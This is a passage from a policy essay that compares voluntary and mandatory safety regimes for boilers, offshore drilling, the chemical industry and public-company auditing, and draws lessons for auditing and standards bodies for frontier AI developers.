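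In 1907 Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules, whose members represented boiler makers, boiler users, insurers and operating engineers. The board issued the first legal code for building boilers in the United States. Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then faced the prospect of different rules in every state, so a boiler built for Ohio might be illegal in a neighboring state.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, appointed a committee in 1911 to write a uniform boiler code, and the committee completed the first edition in 1914. The code had no legal force until states adopted it, which several did within a few years. Manufacturers lobbied more states to adopt it because they wanted one set of rules. AI developers have a similar reason to want Congress to replace the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

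ASME still writes the code and certifies manufacturers. Inspectors who work for states or insurers check the boilers, and a state can forbid the use of a boiler that fails inspection. ASME therefore needs no power to punish anyone. An AI standards body could work the same way if a legislature cited its standards in law and required a public agency to enforce them.

### The limits of citing a private standard

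A law that cites a standard usually has to specify an edition. Under federal rules, an agency that incorporates a private document adopts only the edition it names, not later revisions. Suppose a regulation cites the 2025 edition of a boiler code, and in 2027 the engineers who maintain it discover that one type of weld is weaker than they thought. Even after they revise the code, a company can legally keep using that weld until the agency changes the regulation.

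Regulations often lag behind the standards they adopt. ASME now revises its boiler code every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which applies parts of the code to reactors, has to amend its own regulations to adopt a new edition, and it often adds conditions. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, still has a rule on flammable liquids based largely on a 1969 fire code. OSHA does not penalise employers who follow a newer standard that protects workers at least as well, but it cannot use the newer standard to penalise an employer who follows the old rule.

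A legislature could avoid this by requiring companies to follow whichever edition is current. But the private body could then change the law by revising its standard, without a vote by elected officials. Courts in several states have struck down laws that adopted future editions in advance. Other courts have been more tolerant when the private body wrote its standard mainly for a purpose other than regulation, because it then had less reason to use the standard to steer the law. A body that AI developers founded partly to shape regulation would have trouble making that argument.

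The difficulty would be severe for AI. If Congress required models to pass the tests that the Standards Authority used on 1 January 2027, those tests might be out of date within a year. If Congress instead required models to pass whatever tests the Authority currently used, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could change their competitors' legal duties by changing the tests. The grid law avoids both problems because it names no edition and makes each standard binding when FERC approves it, but every change has to wait for FERC's approval.

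People also disagree about who may read and copy a private standard that has become law. Standards bodies copyright and sell their documents, and a full set of the boiler code costs thousands of dollars. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled that a private group could not use its copyright to stop a man from posting on his website the building codes that two small Texas towns had adopted as law.

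Another appeals court reached a similar result on narrower grounds in 2023. Three standards bodies had sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legally binding standards online for free. The court held that posting them without commercial gain was fair use, but did not decide whether standards lose their copyright when a law cites them. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the European Commission's refusal to give the same nonprofit and an Irish group access to four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in letting people read them.

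The standards bodies answer that sales of the standards pay for drafting them. If anyone can copy a standard for free, the bodies may have to rely more on money from the industries they write rules for. Some offer free online versions that people can read but not download or print. A bill in Congress, the Pro Codes Act, would protect the copyright of bodies that do this.

A frontier AI body's founders would fund it, so it would not depend on selling documents. But it would have to keep its test questions secret, so a developer could lose market access for failing a test it had never seen. Publishing an outline of each test, as FINRA does for its exams, would make this less unfair.

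### Offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon

The US government knew of a serious danger in offshore drilling but left the industry's rules voluntary for many years. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then required each operator to show the regulator how it would control the main dangers on its installations. In the United States, the Minerals Management Service considered requiring safety-management programmes in 1991. The industry offered to write its own standard, and in 1993 its main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), published Recommended Practice 75, which was voluntary.

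The practice describes how a company should organise its safety work. The company identifies hazards, writes operating procedures, trains its staff, reviews changes to equipment, investigates accidents and audits the whole system. Like an AI developer's safety framework, the practice leaves many technical decisions to the company.

The agency encouraged companies to follow the practice but did not require it. In June 2009 it proposed making four parts of the practice compulsory. BP objected that September, arguing that voluntary programmes had been very successful. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days.

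The government's final rule, issued in October 2010, cited the whole of Recommended Practice 75 and gave operators until 15 November 2011 to comply. The regulator can now fine an operator more than $50,000 a day for a violation or order it to stop work. A deepwater rig can cost several hundred thousand dollars a day, so a stop-work order is usually the greater threat.

The rule requires companies to have a safety system, but it cannot guarantee that the system works. BP already had one in 2010. The rule has also become outdated, as rules that cite a specific edition of a standard often do. API published a new edition of the practice in 2019, and years later the regulation still cited the 2004 edition.

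At first, an operator could use its own qualified staff to audit its system. A second rule, issued in 2013, required an accredited outside firm to lead the audits from June 2015. It also gave every worker the authority to stop work that posed an immediate danger. An AI law could include a similar stop-work provision, for example by letting any engineer halt a test in which agents seemed to be reaching external systems.

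The Center for Offshore Safety, which the industry set up in 2011 as part of API, accredits the audit firms. The national commission on the oil spill had recommended an industry safety body modelled on INPO but wanted it kept separate from API, which lobbies for the oil companies. The commission also criticised API's standards for reflecting what almost every operator could easily achieve instead of best practice. The Center has its own governing board, and its members share information about incidents and audit results, which probably helps them learn from each other. But critics can fairly object that a trade association's subsidiary decides who is qualified to audit the association's members. The operators also choose and pay their auditors, as AI developers do under the White House accord and the Illinois law.

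### How long the change took

| | Event that led to binding rules | Time from voluntary to mandatory | Legal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Blackout of August 2003 | 39 years, from 1968 to 2007 | A federal law makes NERC's standards binding once FERC approves them |
| Boilers | Brockton explosion of 1905 | A few years from the code of 1914; Massachusetts had its own rules by 1907 | State laws and regulations cite the engineers' code |
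| Offshore drilling | Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 | 18 years, from 1993 to 2011 | A federal regulation cites the industry's practice |

The table includes only industries whose voluntary standards became mandatory, so it cannot show how often that happens. An estimate would also have to count the industries whose standards stayed voluntary, including those that had disasters.

Even these industries had disasters that did not lead to binding rules. The blackout of 1965 produced a voluntary council, and the grid's rules stayed voluntary after large blackouts in 1977 and 1996. Piper Alpha changed the law in Britain but not in the United States. When the American government did act on the grid and offshore drilling, it made existing voluntary standards mandatory. The offshore regulation came out less than six months after the blowout, largely because API had written the text in 1993.

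## Chemicals and accounting: self-regulation without effective sanctions

The American chemical industry has run its own safety and environmental programme since the late 1980s, but in the early years no outsider had to check whether companies followed its rules. Large US audit firms reviewed each other, but Arthur Andersen passed its review just after its client Enron collapsed. Researchers have since measured what the chemical programme achieved, and Congress has replaced the accountants' system with an inspector that audit firms cannot avoid.

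### The chemical industry's codes

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because the public hardly distinguished between companies. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

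The industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. It began in 1988, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), and the association's members ratified it in October 1989. A company had to adopt it to remain a member.

Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, distribution, how customers handled products, and relations with neighbours. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices.

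Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that at first only a consultant who added up the answers knew how any one company was doing. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1996 the board set a deadline of the end of 1999 for adopting every practice and began to contact companies that lagged. Some reportedly left the association under the pressure.

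A trade association depends on its members' fees, which gives it a financial reason not to expel them. The chemical distributors' association was still much stricter. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their policies to an outside reviewer, and later nine more for refusing inspections. Nash explains that chemical manufacturers had begun to audit their distributors and could stop supplying those that did badly. Distributors preferred one common audit to a separate one from every supplier.

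### Whether members cut pollution faster

Since 1987, US law has required factories to report their emissions of toxic chemicals, and the government publishes the figures. King and Lenox used these figures to study 3,606 chemical plants at about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of workers and branch of the industry, and compared the prediction with what the plant reported. They considered a company to have improved if its plants became cleaner relative to similar plants elsewhere.

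Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore cautioned against concluding that membership made pollution worse, though they found no evidence that it helped.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members reduced their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it.

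Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to separate the effect of membership in Responsible Care from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that were unrelated to pollution at the plant being studied. If new rules forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining would cost Dow less, and its Louisiana plant could enter the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The method would give misleading results if Dow also used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

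Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so joining offset almost four years of average reductions. The exact figure is uncertain, but neither this analysis nor an earlier draft found that members polluted less on average. The earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average effect on pollution per worker, and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis.

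### Cover for weak firms, or less effort after joining

One explanation is that heavy polluters joined because membership made them look much like careful companies and let them argue after an accident that they had followed normal industry practice. King and Lenox found that companies with high emissions for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to be members. But the presence of these companies cannot fully explain the slow progress, because heavy polluters generally improved faster than others the following year.

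The other explanation is that companies made less effort once membership had eased the pressure from regulators and campaigners. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's results support this, since their method was meant to remove the effect of which companies chose to join. But the companies that joined late in King and Lenox's sample did not noticeably change their performance afterwards, which is evidence against this explanation. Both explanations are probably partly true. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990.

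Members did better on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies had more reason to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and makes the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from emissions. AI developers may similarly work harder to prevent failures that embarrass them than to reduce risks that fall on other people.

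### Outside certification and the industry's reply

Starting in 2005, the association required companies to get outside certification. According to Quality Digest, companies had to show that their headquarters and plants met one of two management standards, and they had to publish performance data.

Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other plants before and after the change, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. These results do not rule out a small benefit.

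The most likely reason is that certifiers examined how a company managed safety rather than how much it polluted. According to Nash, the optional reviews of the 1990s checked whether a company had a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. A company could also meet a management standard without cutting its emissions.

King himself became more optimistic. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he praised the industry for adding outside checks and a way to discipline members, and wrote that the changes seemed to be helping. But he relied on research published in 2005, when compulsory certification had just begun. The later studies had five more years of data.

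The industry has defended the programme throughout. In 2002 the American Chemistry Council's vice president for Responsible Care, Terry Yosie, told the Duke Chronicle that the council was taking the criticism seriously and had already replaced the old codes. In July 2026, the council reported in *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) that its members' rate of workplace injuries and illnesses had fallen by more than 26% since 2017. It also says that its members are three times safer than the chemical business overall. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004.

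Responsible Care did not necessarily cause the fall in injuries. Its members tend to be larger than other chemical companies, and large companies may be safer anyway. Worker injury figures also do not measure pollution outside the plants.

The chemical industry's experience suggests that the Illinois audits of AI developers will achieve little if the developers' frameworks contain no measurable targets. Outsiders will also need data to test developers' claims. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims only because the law made every plant publish its emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. California's summaries of AI safety incidents will be anonymous, so researchers will not be able to use them to compare developers.

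### Accountants reviewing accountants

A public company hires an outside accounting firm to check its accounts, so that investors do not have to trust its managers. After critical hearings in Congress, the accounting profession avoided legislation by setting up its own scheme in 1977. Every three years, another firm reviewed each firm that audited public companies. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, monitored the reviews.

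The board depended on the profession for funding. In 2000, the profession's organisation refused to pay for work the SEC had requested, which was to examine whether the largest firms were obeying the rules against owning shares in their clients. A later charter gave the board an initial budget of $5.2 million (Public Oversight Board, 2002), but the board still could not fine an audit firm or take away its right to work. The profession's disciplinary committee could not compel witnesses to testify, and it usually waited until lawsuits were over before acting.

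Enron, an energy trader in Houston, hid its debts in partnerships. Accounting rules at the time let it leave a partnership off its books only if outsiders supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital, among other conditions. Some of the partnerships failed this test, but Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so a dispute with Enron's managers could have cost Andersen far more than the audit fee. In November 2001 Enron reduced its reported profits for past years by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in December.

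Deloitte was reviewing Andersen at the time and added extra checks because of Enron. It still found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Its previous review, in 1998, had reported no problems. This time Deloitte criticised some of Andersen's paperwork and its communication with clients' audit committees, but passed the firm overall (Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT*, 2002).

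The design of the reviews helps to explain this. Reviewers mainly tested whether a firm had a sound system of quality control and followed it, so a firm could pass even if it had badly mishandled its work for one important client. The large firms also had little reason to be harsh, because each would soon face a review by a competitor.

On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, outlined a new system that had no place for the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the board's members voted to dissolve it. They told Pitt in a letter that they "had no other recourse". The board closed on 1 May.

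Andersen did not survive either. Its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

### What Congress changed in 2002

Another of Andersen's clients, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted a still larger fraud in June 2002. The next month, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation. The SEC appoints the board's five members, approves its rules and budget, and hears appeals against its penalties.

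An accounting firm must now register with the PCAOB before it may audit a public company. If the PCAOB revokes the registration, the firm can no longer do those audits, much as a broker loses its securities business when FINRA expels it.

PCAOB employees inspect audit firms every year if they have more than 100 public-company clients, and smaller firms at least every three years. They select audits, read the files and question the staff. The PCAOB publishes a report on each inspection, but it keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

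The Act originally allowed fines of up to $2 million per violation for a firm, or $15 million if the violation was deliberate, reckless or repeated. The limits have since risen with inflation. The PCAOB's largest fine through 2025 was $25 million, which KPMG's Dutch firm paid in 2024 over widespread cheating in internal training tests. The fines fund scholarships for accounting students, so the PCAOB gains nothing by imposing them.

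The PCAOB's budget comes mainly from a compulsory levy on public companies that rises with their market value. An auditor is not allowed to approve the accounts of a company that is behind on the levy. Audit firms therefore cannot cut off this funding, although the SEC can.

The Act also bars auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, the design of financial software and internal auditing. They may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees. The independent directors on that committee, rather than the managers, now hire the auditor, but the company still pays.

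### Auditors paid by their clients

Auditors can favour a client without meaning to. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore describe an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that they had been hired by the company, and half by another firm that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the company's accounts. No fees were at stake in the experiment, so auditors may feel more pressure to please a client in a real audit, but there they also risk lawsuits if they are wrong.

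Evidence from real audits is more mixed. In 2002 Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less likely to warn that a client might fail. They thought fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the extra fees. That fear is weaker when mistakes rarely come to light. False accounts often end in a public bankruptcy, but an AI auditor could overlook a dangerous ability that nobody misuses for years.

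Inspection appears to improve audits even when the client still pays the auditor. Some countries long refused to let PCAOB inspectors visit their audit firms, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign firms that faced inspection with those that did not. His 2016 study found that firms open to inspection issued more warnings that clients might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The countries differed in other ways too, but the result is more encouraging than those of the chemical certification studies. PCAOB inspectors examine actual audits, and their findings can lead to fines. The pollution trial in Gujarat also relied partly on repeat checks.

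### What inspectors have found

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The company's accounts may still be correct. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so the rates overstate how common the problem is. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for the six largest firms.

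| Firm | Inspected in 2023 | Inspected in 2024 | Inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer of 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds of such a large fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and calculates that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. He suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, since firms can challenge a draft report in private.

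Kramer admits this is speculation. His comparison also starts in 2022, and the Big Four's rate was as low as 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. But the law keeps the drafts confidential, so investors cannot tell whether the audits improved or the inspector became more lenient.

Other auditors still do much worse, and sound audits are evidently not routine even after two decades of inspection. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB found a deficiency rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% the year before. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025.

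### Political control of the PCAOB

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act originally let the SEC dismiss PCAOB members only for serious misconduct or neglect. After PCAOB inspectors criticised a small Nevada audit firm, the firm challenged this limit in court. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the limit gave the president too little control over the board, because he could dismiss SEC commissioners only for good cause. The Court left the PCAOB in place but let the SEC dismiss its members at will.

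Administrations of both parties have used that power. The SEC removed the PCAOB's chairman in 2021, under President Biden, and under President Trump it has replaced all but one of the board's members. It has also cut the PCAOB's budget and required it to reduce its staff. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate took that provision out.

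The PCAOB's enforcement fell sharply after its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025. That year, it completed 28 cases against auditors before she left and five afterwards, and it imposed more than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in fines under her leadership, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, used to work at EY. In June 2026 he set out plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*), and the PCAOB proposed to drop a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*), and in September it voted to relax the quality-control standard as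 a whole (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*).

Some of these rules may have cost more than they were worth. The levy and the ban on selling other services protect the PCAOB and the auditors mainly from commercial pressure, and do little to protect them from an administration that wants less inspection. An AI inspectorate under a federal agency would be exposed in the same way.

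### Auditing AI developers

AI auditing has even weaker checks than accounting had before 2002, because neither the White House accord nor the Illinois law requires anyone to review the auditor's work. The history of accounting suggests that developers could keep choosing and paying their auditors if an inspectorate with compulsory funding re-examined the audits and published the results. The inspectorate could re-examine every audit because there are so few frontier developers. It would also need the right to see unredacted files.

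AI audits are harder to check than financial audits because AI auditors have no agreed figures to measure against. An accountant can ask a bank whether a company has $10 million in its account, and investigators could show that Enron's books were wrong because some of its partnerships fell short of a stated 3% minimum. If one AI auditor gets a model to complete three of ten hacking tasks and another, with better tools, gets it to complete seven, an inspector could not call the first negligent without a rule on how hard an auditor has to try.

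Accountants also deal with uncertain quantities, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Auditing standards specify how to test such estimates even when nobody knows the true figure, so inspectors can fault a firm's testing, as they often do with BDO and Grant Thornton. AI evaluators could similarly agree on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and whether its safeguards are switched off.

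Until then, auditors can check simpler facts, such as whether a developer ran a promised test before release, who can copy the model's weights, and whether agents can reach the internet from a test environment. These checks would be useful, but the chemical industry's certifiers also checked procedures, and researchers found no resulting fall in emissions.
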